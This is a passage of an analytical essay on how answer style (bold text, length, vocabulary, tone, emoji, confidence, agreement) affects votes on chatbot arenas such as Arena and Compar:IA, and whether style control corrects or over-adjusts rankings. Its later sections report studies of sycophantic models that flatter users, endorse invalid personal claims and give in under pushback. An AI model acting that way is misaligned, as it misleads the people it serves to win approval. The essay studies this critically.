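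The loading-time result is the most surprising, because people usually dislike waiting. Scale AI suggested that users take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, but added that some unmeasured factor might be responsible instead. Later evidence favours the second explanation. In November 2025, Scale tested GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, and more thinking time did not improve its rank. Without style control, the model ranked 18th at low and medium effort and 20th at high effort.

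Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, tested the idea more directly on Compar:IA, using delays that were caused by congestion at the companies serving the models and were unrelated to the answers' content. Across 324,029 conversations, the slower answers did not win detectably more often, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. The two sites have different voters, so this does not refute Scale's result. But in ordinary use slow answers also tend to be longer, and reasoning models take more time over hard questions, so a loading-time column can easily pick up the effects of these other factors.

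Scale AI also has a commercial interest in the ranking, since it sells evaluations to AI developers and promotes Showdown as more trustworthy than its rivals. It promises not to share the votes behind the ranking with outsiders, and not to share similar data until it is at least 60 days old. This makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but it also prevents anyone outside the company from calculating the missing coefficients.

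### Compar:IA: formatting alone

Zilinskas and colleagues published the most detailed study of markdown and arena votes on 30 September 2026. They used the data Compar:IA released in July 2026 and kept the last decisive vote of each conversation. For the formatting analysis, they dropped three models with fewer than 100 battles each, which left 116 models and 137,113 of the 137,293 battles.

Compar:IA drew both models at random in 72% of the battles. Users chose the pair themselves in 19%, and most of the rest matched a large model against a small one by design. The user-chosen pairs could affect the results if people who choose their own models also have particular tastes in formatting. When the researchers kept only the random pairs, the coefficient for bold text barely changed, from +19.0% to +20.2%.

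The paper reports each coefficient as a percentage change in win odds, which saves the reader one step in converting it to a win probability. It fits the formatting features one at a time, then together, and finally alongside length and seven measures of language. Every fit includes a column for each model.

| Feature | Fitted alone | Formatting features together | With length and language |
|---|---|---|---|
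| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

(The fifth formatting feature, emoji, had a small positive coefficient.)

In the formatting-only model, an extra standard deviation of bold text was worth about 30 points, compared with 15 for headers and 11 for lists. Each figure is smaller than the one for the feature on its own, for the same reason that Arena's markdown coefficients shrank when LMSYS added length. The drop is clearest for lists, which appear to raise the odds of winning by about 17% when measured alone but have almost no effect once the regression includes twelve other features. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading any of these columns as a feature's own contribution.

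The last column uses fewer battles, 127,092, because some answers lacked one of the language measures. On those same battles, the coefficient for bold text fell from +20.4% with formatting alone to +11.0% with everything else included, or from about 32 points to 18. The smaller sample therefore did not cause the drop.

### Compar:IA: adding length and vocabulary

Vocabulary variety has the largest positive coefficient in the full model, at about 27 points per standard deviation. To measure it, the researchers moved a 50-word window along each answer, divided the number of different words in the window by 50 at every position, and averaged the results. A simpler measure, the share of different words in the whole text, falls as a text gets longer because common words repeat. The windowed version had almost no correlation with length (0.05).

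It is harder to say what voters were responding to. The result held when the researchers left out French function words such as articles and prepositions (+11.7%), and when they left out capitalised words as a rough way of removing names (+13.3%). A second measure of variety gave +12.7%. Voters may prefer less repetitive answers, or answers with more specific and technical content. The researchers rightly avoid calling this a taste for rich vocabulary, since a detailed answer about kidney disease will score well for variety without being elegantly written.

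Length had a coefficient of +8.3%, or about 14 points, though this is not on the same scale as Arena's 43. It would probably be higher if the regression did not also include the simpler vocabulary measure, which has a coefficient of −26.3%. Longer answers almost automatically score lower on that measure, so its negative coefficient gives them an advantage that is due to length. Length had the largest coefficient when the researchers first added it to the formatting features, but its coefficient shrank when they added the language measures.

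The coefficients for headers and length also depended more on the sample than those for bold text and vocabulary variety did. On the random pairs, the full model's estimates for bold text (+12.4%) and vocabulary variety (+16.0%) stayed close to the main estimates, but those for headers and length fell to +5.1% and +5.0%. The results for bold text and vocabulary variety are therefore the study's most reliable.

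### Length matters most when answers are short

The average for length combines a strong association among shorter answers with a much weaker one among longer answers. Half of the answers on Compar:IA had fewer than 691 tokens. Among these, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, or about 64 points. Among the longer answers, it was associated with 6.3% higher odds, or about 11 points.

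The researchers measured length differences in tokens, which partly explains the split. Under Arena's proportional formula, 300 extra tokens make nearly five times as much difference to a 200-token answer as to a 1,500-token one. The two coefficients differ by a factor of six when converted to log-odds, so voters who judged length proportionally would produce most of the split.

The extra text may also be more useful in a short answer. A 200-token reply about a persistent headache may leave out when to see a doctor, and another 300 tokens may add that. A 1,500-token reply has probably covered it already, so another 300 tokens are more likely to be padding. Refusals and failed answers add to the pattern because they tend to be short and lose for good reasons, and the regression has no feature that records them.

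Voters who are impressed by length itself would produce this curve, and so would voters who want a complete answer. But people don't simply pick the longer text whatever its length, since more text made very little difference at 1,500 tokens.

The regression has only one length coefficient, so it corrects too little when both answers are short and too much when both are long. Developers whose models give brief answers could reasonably object to the undercorrection.

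Vocabulary variety showed the opposite pattern, with +4.5% among shorter answers and +16.5% among longer ones. This may be because repetition is more noticeable in a long answer.

### One message or several

Zilinskas and colleagues also compared votes cast after a single message with votes cast after two or more. About 89% of the battles had only one message. In the formatting-only model, the effect of bold text was +30.1% in single-message battles and +7.4% in longer conversations, or about 46 and 12 points. The effect of headers fell from +11.1% to +6.8%, while that of lists hardly changed.

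The +30.1% for single messages is well above the overall figure of +19.0%, even though most battles are single-message. Part of the gap comes from the cap on extreme differences, which by itself raises the overall figure to +22.3%. Longer conversations probably account for the rest, because they contain the largest differences in bold text and so have a disproportionate effect on the overall estimate.

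The contrast remained when the researchers included length and language:

| Feature | One message | Two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +15.8% | +3.1% |
| Headers | +8.6% | +3.5% |
| Length | +10.9% | +7.7% |
| Vocabulary variety | +16.2% | +13.7% |

Bold and headers, which a person can see at a glance, lost most of their advantage in longer conversations, and these drops are statistically significant. The other two features, which take some reading or scrolling to notice, kept most of their advantage, and their drops are not statistically significant.

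The smaller formatting coefficient for long conversations may have a technical cause. The researchers counted all of a model's replies as one text, so ten extra bold passages in a single reply count the same as ten spread over four replies, where they are much less conspicuous. If voters respond to formatting in proportion to the amount of text, the coefficient would be smaller for long conversations even if voters read short and long conversations in the same way. But the same argument applies to length, and the length coefficient fell only slightly.

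### Subject and task

Bold text had a positive coefficient in all fourteen subjects that the researchers analysed separately. It was highest for politics and government (+63.7%), law (+43.9%) and health (+36.0%), and lowest for business (+16.9%) and education (+15.0%). The smaller groups have wide margins of error, and in three of them the interval includes zero.

Termignon and colleagues advise against reading much into the order of the subjects. The low figure for education might reflect how schools use the site, since the researchers describe workshops in which participants discuss the answers together, which could make them less swayed by bold type. But Compar:IA does not record who is voting or where, so its data can't show whether this is the reason.

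Task matters more than subject, because some tasks call for formatting and others don't. The researchers sorted the opening prompts into ten task types with French keyword rules. They had not validated the rules, and about a third of the prompts ended up in "other", so the table is a rough guide. An asterisk marks an estimate whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Task | Battles | Bold | Headers | Lists | Code blocks |
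|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 44,870 | +26.7%* | +7.3%* | +14.4%* | −1.0% |
| Writing | 12,587 | +15.1%* | +9.6%* | +3.8% | −6.1%* |
| Code | 9,749 | +28.1%* | +6.3% | +2.5% | +13.1%* |
| Ideas | 4,408 | +19.1%* | +13.3%* | +3.2% | +6.4% |
| List or table | 2,956 | +7.8% | +16.9%* | −3.3% | +16.8%* |
| Summary | 2,943 | +34.7%* | +10.2% | +2.0% | −4.5% |
| Advice | 2,618 | +38.9%* | −0.7% | −1.6% | −1.5% |
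| Translation | 2,451 | −11.8% | +3.0% | +12.1% | +23.2%* |
| Mathematics | 1,472 | +16.3% | +1.5% | +4.7% | +10.3% |

Translation is the only task in which bold text has a negative coefficient. The interval includes zero, so bold text gave no detectable advantage in translation, but we can't conclude that it hurt. A negative effect would make sense, because someone who wants a paragraph translated into English would have to delete any bold type added to it.

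The results for code blocks are the most informative. Code blocks seemed to make no difference across all tasks combined (+0.8%), but responses with them won more often in programming, translation and tables, and less often in writing. In translation, a code block may serve as a box from which the user can copy the text. Voters in these groups were not rewarding markup for its own sake, since their preference for code blocks depended on the task.

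Usefulness explains the results for bold text less clearly. Bold text did well in summaries and advice, where picking out the main points helps, but also in programming, where its purpose is less obvious.

### How carefully voters read

Voters can see bold text before they start reading, so a preference for it seems to be a sign of skimming. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that voters may read with different levels of attention, relying more on visible cues when they have seen only one reply from each model. They present this as a hypothesis, because the number of messages does not measure attention. Voters also choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who send several messages may differ from the others in their questions, their patience or the quality of the answers they received. By the third message, they have also seen whether each model follows corrections, which is a better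 basis for judgment than layout.

Even in single-message votes, vocabulary variety had as large a coefficient as bold text (+16.2% against +15.8%). Voters probably had to read at least some of the answer to respond to its vocabulary, unless varied vocabulary tends to come with some visible feature that the researchers did not measure.

Bold text may also help people who read carefully, for example by making the key warning in a medical answer easier to find. The researchers cite a meta-analysis of 103 experiments with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people remember and apply what they had learned. Those participants were studying teaching materials, not choosing between two chatbots, so the comparison is loose.

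*RSI Arena* counted a vote only if the person had been on the page long enough to read both answers, and it occasionally inserted a battle in which one answer was off topic. In the first round, voters passed 100 of 102 of these tests. The advantages for length and formatting persisted in the remaining votes, so random or hurried clicking can't be the whole explanation. But the checks are easy to pass, because someone can spend a minute on a page without reading it, and an off-topic answer is obvious at a glance.

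The clearest evidence that votes depend on more than an answer's words comes from an accident of Compar:IA's design. Since March 2026, when a user's opening prompt matches one that a model has already answered, the site has chosen at random whether to show the stored answer all at once or a new one word by word. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that the site had delivered both ways. These texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once.

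Voters could also tick reasons for their choice, and they called the instant version less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect, although every word was the same. Perhaps people skim a block of text that appears suddenly, or perhaps it looks like a stock reply. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. It also didn't vary bold text or length, so it gives no estimate of how much of the markdown advantage comes from voters' mistakes. But given this result, a voter's complaint that an answer is incomplete is weak evidence that anything was missing from it.

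## Measuring emoji, warmth, confidence and agreement

A program can count emoji as easily as bold passages, but it can't reliably detect warmth by searching for set phrases. "Great question" may be friendly in one answer and sarcastic in another. Confidence is also hard to detect this way, because an answer can sound certain without using any particular word. Agreement is even harder to measure, because whether an answer flatters the user depends on whether the user was right. Researchers who want to include these traits in a regression usually ask another AI model to label the answers, and any labeling errors affect the coefficients.

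### How reliable the labels are

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, checked labels of this kind against human judgement. Their software shows an AI model two answers and asks which has more of a trait, or whether the trait applies at all. Two of the researchers answered the same questions by hand for 101 Arena battles and ten traits, without seeing the AI's choices. The table gives the results for three traits with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model the researchers used for their main results. It counts only battles in which both the researchers and the model judged that the trait applied.

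| Which answer... | The two people agreed | The AI agreed with the people |
|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 89% | 95% |
| makes more confident statements | 67% | 84% |
| is more factually correct | 90% | 64% |

The AI could agree with the two people more often than they agreed with each other because the researchers treated a trait as not applying when the two chose opposite answers. Still, 67% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. If two researchers who have discussed the task can't reliably tell which answer sounds more confident, a coefficient for confidence measures something vague.

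Random labeling mistakes make a preference look weaker than it is. Suppose voters choose the more confident answer 60% of the time, and the AI identifies that answer correctly 84% of the time. The answer labeled "more confident" then wins only 0.84 × 60% + 0.16 × 40% = 56.8% of battles. Systematic mistakes are worse because they can make voters appear to have a preference they don't have. If the AI tends to call neatly formatted answers confident, the coefficient for confidence will include some of the effect of formatting.

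The labels also depend on which AI does the labelling. Findeis and colleagues had two models compare the same GPT-5.1 Chat and GPT-4o answers, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means the largest possible difference. GPT-5.1 Chat was slightly less confident than GPT-4o according to Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels (−0.12), but much more confident according to Claude Haiku 4.5's (+0.44).

### Sentiment control

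In April 2025, LMArena added emoji and tone to the four features of style control and called the result sentiment control. Gemini 2.0 Flash read each conversation and gave the chatbot's side one of five labels, from "very negative" (angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive) to "very positive" (excited and very cheerful). LMArena instructed it to ignore the user's messages and the subject of the conversation.

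LMArena published an example of each label but no comparison with human labels, and two of the examples show how easily tone is confused with content. In the "very negative" one, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot replies that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. The reply is blunt but correct. In the "negative" one, a user asks how many sisters Sally has if each of her three brothers has two sisters. The chatbot tells the user that one detail was unnecessary, then gives Sally seven sisters instead of one. Voters who reject this answer may be objecting to the arithmetic rather than the tone.

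LMArena fitted the regression with all the features and then again without length and markdown:

| Feature | All features | Tone and emoji only |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | +0.029 | +0.042 |
| Positive | +0.015 | +0.026 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | +0.001 |
| Emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |

The tone coefficients are meaningful only relative to each other, because every answer has exactly one of the five labels and a bonus given to all of them would cancel out in every battle. The gap between very positive and neutral is 0.054. LMArena does not state whether it entered each label as 0 or 1. If it did, the gap is worth about 9 points. If it standardised the labels as it does the other features, the gap would be larger, for example 18 points if a tenth of the answers were very positive and half were neutral.

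Both figures are small compared with the raw win rates, which LMArena also published. Each cell shows how often an answer with the tone on the left beat one with the tone at the top.

| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |
| Negative | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Neutral | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
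| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, a gap of about 98 points. Most of this gap disappears in the regression. Leaving out length and markdown restores only about 15 points (with plain labels), so most of the raw advantage must come from the remaining columns, which represent the models. LMArena had noticed that newer models wrote more expressively than older ones. If the newer models were also better, cheerful answers would win more often even if voters ignored the cheerfulness.

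In the regression, voters slightly favoured cheerful answers over neutral ones from equally strong models. Arena reads the table as evidence that voters prefer emotional expression to dry, factual answers, which is a stronger claim than the regression supports. Arena also cautions that the analysis is observational.

Oddly, very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena's likely explanation is prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asks for an insult and prefers the model that delivers one. The Egypt example suggests that some very negative answers may also be flat corrections of a false premise, which deserve to beat an answer that plays along. Telling the two apart would require checking the prompts, which Arena doesn't report doing. Either way, the label covers answers that voters like for different reasons, which helps explain why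 its coefficient is close to zero.

When LMArena controlled for length, markdown, tone and emoji together, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose.

Preferences for tone may also differ between groups of raters. Findeis and colleagues compared Arena's votes with PRISM, a collection of about 8,000 conversations on controversial topics gathered from a demographically varied group. Both groups favoured longer and more confident answers, but the PRISM raters had a stronger preference for polite language and liked casual language less. The topics may explain this difference as much as the raters do, since someone discussing abortion probably wants a different tone from someone asking for a limerick.

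### Emoji with and without tone

Emoji had almost no effect in LMArena's regression, where the coefficient of −0.004 amounts to less than one point. In Compar:IA's formatting fit, emoji were associated with 3.5% higher win odds per standard deviation (interval 1.5% to 5.4%), or about 6 points. The figure was 8.8% when Zilinskas and colleagues fitted emoji alone and 3.3% when they added length and language.

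The most obvious difference is that Compar:IA's regression has no variable for tone. Cheerful answers tend to contain more emoji, so the emoji coefficient will include some of the effect of cheerfulness, just as Arena's list coefficient included some of the effect of length. Compar:IA's own emoji estimate shrank from 8.8% to 3.5%, which shows that some of the apparent advantage of emoji comes from other features.

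Other differences could also explain the result. Compar:IA's voters write in French, most of its votes are more recent, and the two sites measure emoji differently. As with lists, Arena's usual formula gives one emoji against none the same value as thirty against none, which would hide any effect of quantity. LMArena published no fit with emoji but without tone, so its tables don't show how much the tone labels changed the emoji estimate. Adding tone labels to Compar:IA's public data would be a fairly inexpensive test.

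Even Arena's near-zero coefficient for emoji shows at most that they made no further difference between answers with the same tone label, not that voters ignore them. Gemini labelled the tone with the emoji included, and LMArena's example of a very positive answer, about James Dean's dog, is full of them. If emoji made that label more likely, the tone coefficients include part of their effect.

### Confidence in arena votes

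There is little evidence on how arena voters respond to confidence, and most of it comes from Findeis and colleagues. They took 10,000 English-language Arena battles from June to August 2024, had Gemini 2.5 Flash label them for 40 traits, and measured how well each trait matched the votes. Their measure, called strength, is the share of battles in which the trait singled out one answer, multiplied by how far the voters' agreement with the trait exceeded chance (0 for a coin flip, 1 for perfect agreement).

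| Most favoured | Strength | Least favoured | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | More concise | −0.09 |
| More verbose | 0.16 | More avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 | Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| More examples | 0.10 | Refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 | Ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 |

A strength of 0.10 is modest. If one answer was clearly more confident in every battle, a strength of 0.10 means voters chose that answer 55% of the time. If one answer was clearly more confident in only half the battles, they chose it in 60% of those.

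These figures don't account for which model wrote each answer. The traits also overlap, since answers that the AI labelled more correct also tended to get the labels for structure, length, examples and confidence. Findeis and colleagues warn that the AI may exaggerate this overlap, for example by assuming that a well-organised answer is correct. Voters may also mark down answers that admit uncertainty because those answers are unhelpful, rather than because they express doubt. For example, a chatbot that responds to a question about today's weather by explaining that it has no live data has admitted a limit but also failed to help.

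Surge AI, a company that sells expert ratings of AI answers, makes a much stronger claim. After reviewing 500 Arena votes and disagreeing with 52% of them, it concluded that on Arena "confidence beats accuracy". In one of its two examples, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, while the losing answer correctly explained that they differ. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. In the other example, voters preferred an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

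Both voters were wrong, but not necessarily because confidence misled them. Surge AI states that the cake-pan answer won because it looked more confident, but a voter who didn't know the sizes of the pans could have voted the same way. Two examples are also weak evidence of how often this happens, since a company looking for mistakes among 500 votes will find some.

Surge AI's 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret. A reviewer who flipped a coin between the two answers would disagree with half the votes, so if the figure described Arena as a whole, the votes would contain almost no information about quality as Surge AI's reviewers saw it. Surge AI doesn't say how it chose the votes, how many people reviewed each one, or how it treated ties. It also has a commercial reason to doubt free votes. The figures from Findeis and colleagues are more favorable to Arena. In them, factual correctness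 (0.11) matters to voters about as much as confidence (0.10), though the correctness labels are the least reliable in their check.

### Confidence in experiments with paid raters

Unlike the Arena figures, an experiment can show how ratings change when an answer is made to sound more or less confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran such an experiment in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using paid workers from Prolific, a recruitment site for research participants. They gave five language models prompts for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added a hidden instruction to some of the prompts. One version told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to be cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar.

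This produced 1,500 answers. One group of workers rated their overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers also marked errors themselves in a sample of 300 answers to estimate the true error rate. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, according to workers | Factual errors, according to researchers |
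|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more assertive, the workers reported fewer factual errors, while the researchers found more. The instructions for marking errors told the workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the workers still missed most of the errors.

The researchers' own column is less precise than it looks. They sampled 300 answers across five versions, including two for simple and complex language, so each version had about 60 and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing. It is safer to conclude that assertive answers contained at least as many errors as ordinary ones and that workers noticed fewer of them.

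The effect of assertiveness on ratings of overall quality is less clear. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.68, but people may think an answer sounds assertive because it is good. The cautious answers also differed in substance. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, the cautious version of one model said it didn't know much about sloe gin and described ordinary gin instead. A low rating for that answer is fair and has little to do with tone. The experiment is therefore better evidence that confident writing makes errors harder to notice than that raters reward confidence for its own sake.

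Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, varied the errors in answers instead of the tone. They chose 40 questions that need no special knowledge, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answer to each, some correct and others deliberately flawed. They edited the answers by hand when GPT-4 failed to include the right flaw. In one answer with major errors, GPT-4 recommends ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress.

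The judges were 377 American workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and 20 experts with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. The workers had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. Wu and Aji turned the choices into ratings on the same 400-point scale that Arena uses.

| Answer | Workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
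| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |

The workers rated a long answer with several major errors 55 points above a short, correct one, which means they would choose it about 58% of the time. When both answers were long, they preferred the correct one to the one with major errors by only 66 points, or 59% of the time. The experts preferred the long, correct answer by 270 points, or 83% of the time, and they also preferred the short, correct answer to the long, wrong one.

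Wu and Aji's main finding is that judges tolerate factual errors better than short answers or bad grammar. For grammar, the workers' margin was only 10 points, which is too small to matter, and the experts clearly preferred the ungrammatical but correct answers. The workers' ratings support the finding about short answers more strongly. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their ratings have wide margins of error.

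In MultiPref, another set of paid ratings that Findeis and colleagues analysed, experts also preferred more verbose answers, with a preference strength of about 0.31, compared with 0.37 for non-experts.

None of these raters were arena voters, who could be more or less influenced by style. Paid workers judge answers to someone else's question and want to finish the task. An arena voter asked the question and may know the answer, or may have asked because they didn't. The models in both experiments are from 2023 and made mistakes that current models would rarely make, but a reader who doesn't check the facts still has only the writing to judge by.

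### Agreement in arena votes

Researchers studying sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) have to judge the user's claim as well as the answer. Confirming a user's belief that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066 is not sycophantic, because the belief is correct.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much answers agreed with the user across three sets of human choices. They work at Meta, whose models Arena ranks. An AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, first decides whether each claim in the user's message is valid, invalid, disputed or impossible to check. It then places each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader's judgements about inappropriate agreement matched human ones in 92% of 299 cases and 93% of another 99.

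They found 12,759 Arena votes on prompts that contained a claim. The winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one in 28.4% of them and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. In the other 51.8% the two answers were equally agreeable. When there was a difference, then, voters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. The average conceals large differences between kinds of claim, and between Arena and the two other sets:

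| Claim in the user's message | Arena | Anthropic crowdworkers | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Disputed moral or personal claims | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

In the Anthropic data, paid crowdworkers imagined they had written the request and chose the more helpful answer. In the Community Alignment project, people from five countries compared four answers at a time.

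Much of the preference is for answers that agree with a user who is right, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that this weakens the claim that people simply reward flattery. But Arena voters favoured agreement most, by 23 points, when users made moral or personal claims that the grader judged invalid. For example, a user might insist that it was fair to read a partner's private messages because the partner had seemed distant. Agreement is most likely to be flattery in these cases, and the other two groups hardly favoured it or slightly disliked it. Arena voters also favoured agreement more when the stakes were high (16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8).

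Arena voters, unlike the other raters, have a personal interest in the question. Someone who describes their own quarrel may not want to vote for the reply that says they were wrong, while a crowdworker reading about a stranger's quarrel has less at stake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the rating task also matters, since Arena asks which answer a person prefers and Community Alignment was designed to study values.

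The +23.4 needs some caution. The researchers report figures for any group with more than 100 votes, and a group of about 100 with the same share of equally agreeable pairs as the whole sample would have a margin of error of about ±13 points. The comparison also doesn't control for model or length, so some of the advantage may come from the quality of the more agreeable models. The direction of the overall result didn't change when two other AI models did the grading.

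Liu's analysis of Arena votes appears to contradict this. Liu's regression included eleven text features, and one of them, a score for sycophancy, had no significant association with winning (p = 0.72). Liu concluded that flattery doesn't predict Arena wins. The regression also included a score for hedging (cautious wording), but Liu doesn't single out its effect.

Liu computed the scores from features of the text without judging its meaning, so they may reflect phrases like "great question" but not whether an answer endorses a false claim. Liu's regression also covers all kinds of prompts, most of which probably contain no claim to agree with. If Bhattacharjee and colleagues drew the full 50,000 Arena battles they allowed for, only about a quarter contained such a claim, so averaging over all the battles would shrink an effect in that quarter to about a quarter of its size. The two results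 are compatible if Arena voters don't care much about compliments but do like answers that take their side.

### How other people rate flattery

The best-known evidence on sycophancy comes from Anthropic's crowdworkers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from the Anthropic data for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They used logistic regression to predict which answer the crowdworkers had chosen. It was right for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as good as a large preference model trained on the same data.

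Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. No feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, which would raise an even match to 56%, equivalent to a lead of about 42 points on Arena's scale. Truthful answers also had an advantage. The regression included both features at once, so crowdworkers favored agreement even after accounting for truthfulness.

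In data from the same source, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that crowdworkers strongly preferred agreeable answers when the claim was valid but only slightly preferred them (+3.4) when a moral or personal claim was invalid. Training a model on these choices might still teach it to agree in general, because the training signal doesn't record why an answer won.

Later studies had people evaluate flattering chatbots directly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9% higher on average than that of non-sycophantic ones. The result was the same whether they considered a hypothetical situation or talked to the AI live. They also had more trust in the sycophantic model's ability and honesty.

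In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, against 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Participants were therefore choosing a chatbot for its company more than for its answers. Arena voters who ask for personal advice may do the same, but those who compare two replies to a question about spreadsheets do not.

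*Sycophancy* also covers several kinds of behaviour that don't always occur together. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) gave a chatbot different personas and had users push back on its answers. The objective persona ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary chatbot and 8.7% for the most sycophantic persona. But when users said they liked a piece of work, the ordinary chatbot increased its praise about as often as the sycophantic personas did. A label based on praise would therefore have rated the ordinary chatbot and the sycophantic personas as similar, despite the large difference in how much they gave in to pressure.

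*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compares answers at five levels, from critical through neutral and affirmative to sycophantic and "hyper-sycophantic". Participants' ratings rose from the critical answers to the neutral or affirmative ones and fell once the answers became sycophantic, though the fall was somewhat smaller for some personal conflicts. In most conditions, participants rated the most flattering answers as less warm. If arena voters react in the same way, a regression with a single linear coefficient for agreement would average the rise and the fall, and the coefficient could be near zero even though voters had clear preferences.

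## Testing whether a style effect is bias or quality

Longer and more heavily formatted answers win more votes, even after the regression accounts for which model wrote them. This may be bias, with voters liking the look of such answers whatever they contain. Termignon and colleagues list this among the likely biases in Compar:IA's data and warn that it is hard to separate from users' genuine preferences. Another explanation is that better answers tend to be fuller and better organised, and voters may choose them for their quality.

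Style control subtracts the same number of points whether the style effect is bias or quality, so it corrects the ranking in the first case but takes away points that the models earned in the second.

### What the adjustment removes

A causal diagram draws an arrow from each cause to its effect. For length, the two readings look like this:

- bias: model → longer answer → vote
- quality: model → more complete answer → vote, with a side arrow from "more complete answer" to "longer answer"

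In the bias diagram, voters respond to length itself. In the quality diagram, they respond only to completeness, which also makes answers longer. The regression has a variable for length but none for completeness, so it attributes the effect of completeness to length.

A better model wins partly because it writes more complete answers, so completeness is a mediator, a variable through which a cause has its effect. Holding completeness constant removes that part of the model's advantage from its score, which statisticians call over-adjustment.

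LMSYS justified style control by calling length a confounder, but conceded that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. Strictly, a confounder in a comparison of two models must affect both the vote and which model answers. Length doesn't affect which model answers, because the model is chosen first and then determines the length. In both diagrams, length lies either on the path from the model to the vote or beside it. The choice is whether points a model wins through longer answers should count towards its score.

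Take LMSYS's example of a reasoning question, which a model can answer with or without writing out its steps. Some invented numbers show how much damage style control could do there. Suppose voters care only about correctness, and toss a coin when both answers are right or both are wrong. Two equally good models sometimes write out their steps and sometimes give only the result. They are right 90% of the time with the steps and 60% without. When only one of them shows its steps:

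- 36% of the time, only the longer answer is right, and it wins;
- 6% of the time, only the shorter answer is right, and the longer one loses;
- 58% of the time, both are right or both are wrong, and the longer one wins half of these.

The longer answer therefore wins 65% of the time. The regression has no variable for correctness, so this advantage appears as a length effect of 0.62 in log-odds, or about 108 Elo points.

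If we add a model that always shows its steps and one that never does, the first also wins 65% of their battles, so the raw ranking puts it 108 points ahead. Style control reduces the gap to zero because the length bonus accounts for all of it. The adjusted ranking therefore shows a tie, even though the first model is right 90% of the time and the second 60%.

The same votes would also appear if the steps made no difference to correctness and people simply picked the longer answer 65% of the time. The regression would again give a gap of zero, but this time it would be correct. No reanalysis of votes and lengths alone can distinguish the two cases, because the data are identical.

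Real votes probably reflect both bias and quality. Models A and B, for example, were 76 points apart in the raw ranking and 42.5 in the adjusted one. The correct gap is 42.5 if voters' preference for longer answers is pure bias, 76 if it comes entirely from those answers being more complete, and should be about 59 if it is half of each.

Style control can also correct too little. A model that doesn't know the answer may ramble, which would make some long answers worse than short ones. The length coefficient would then understate how much voters like length for its own sake.

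### Agreement with benchmarks

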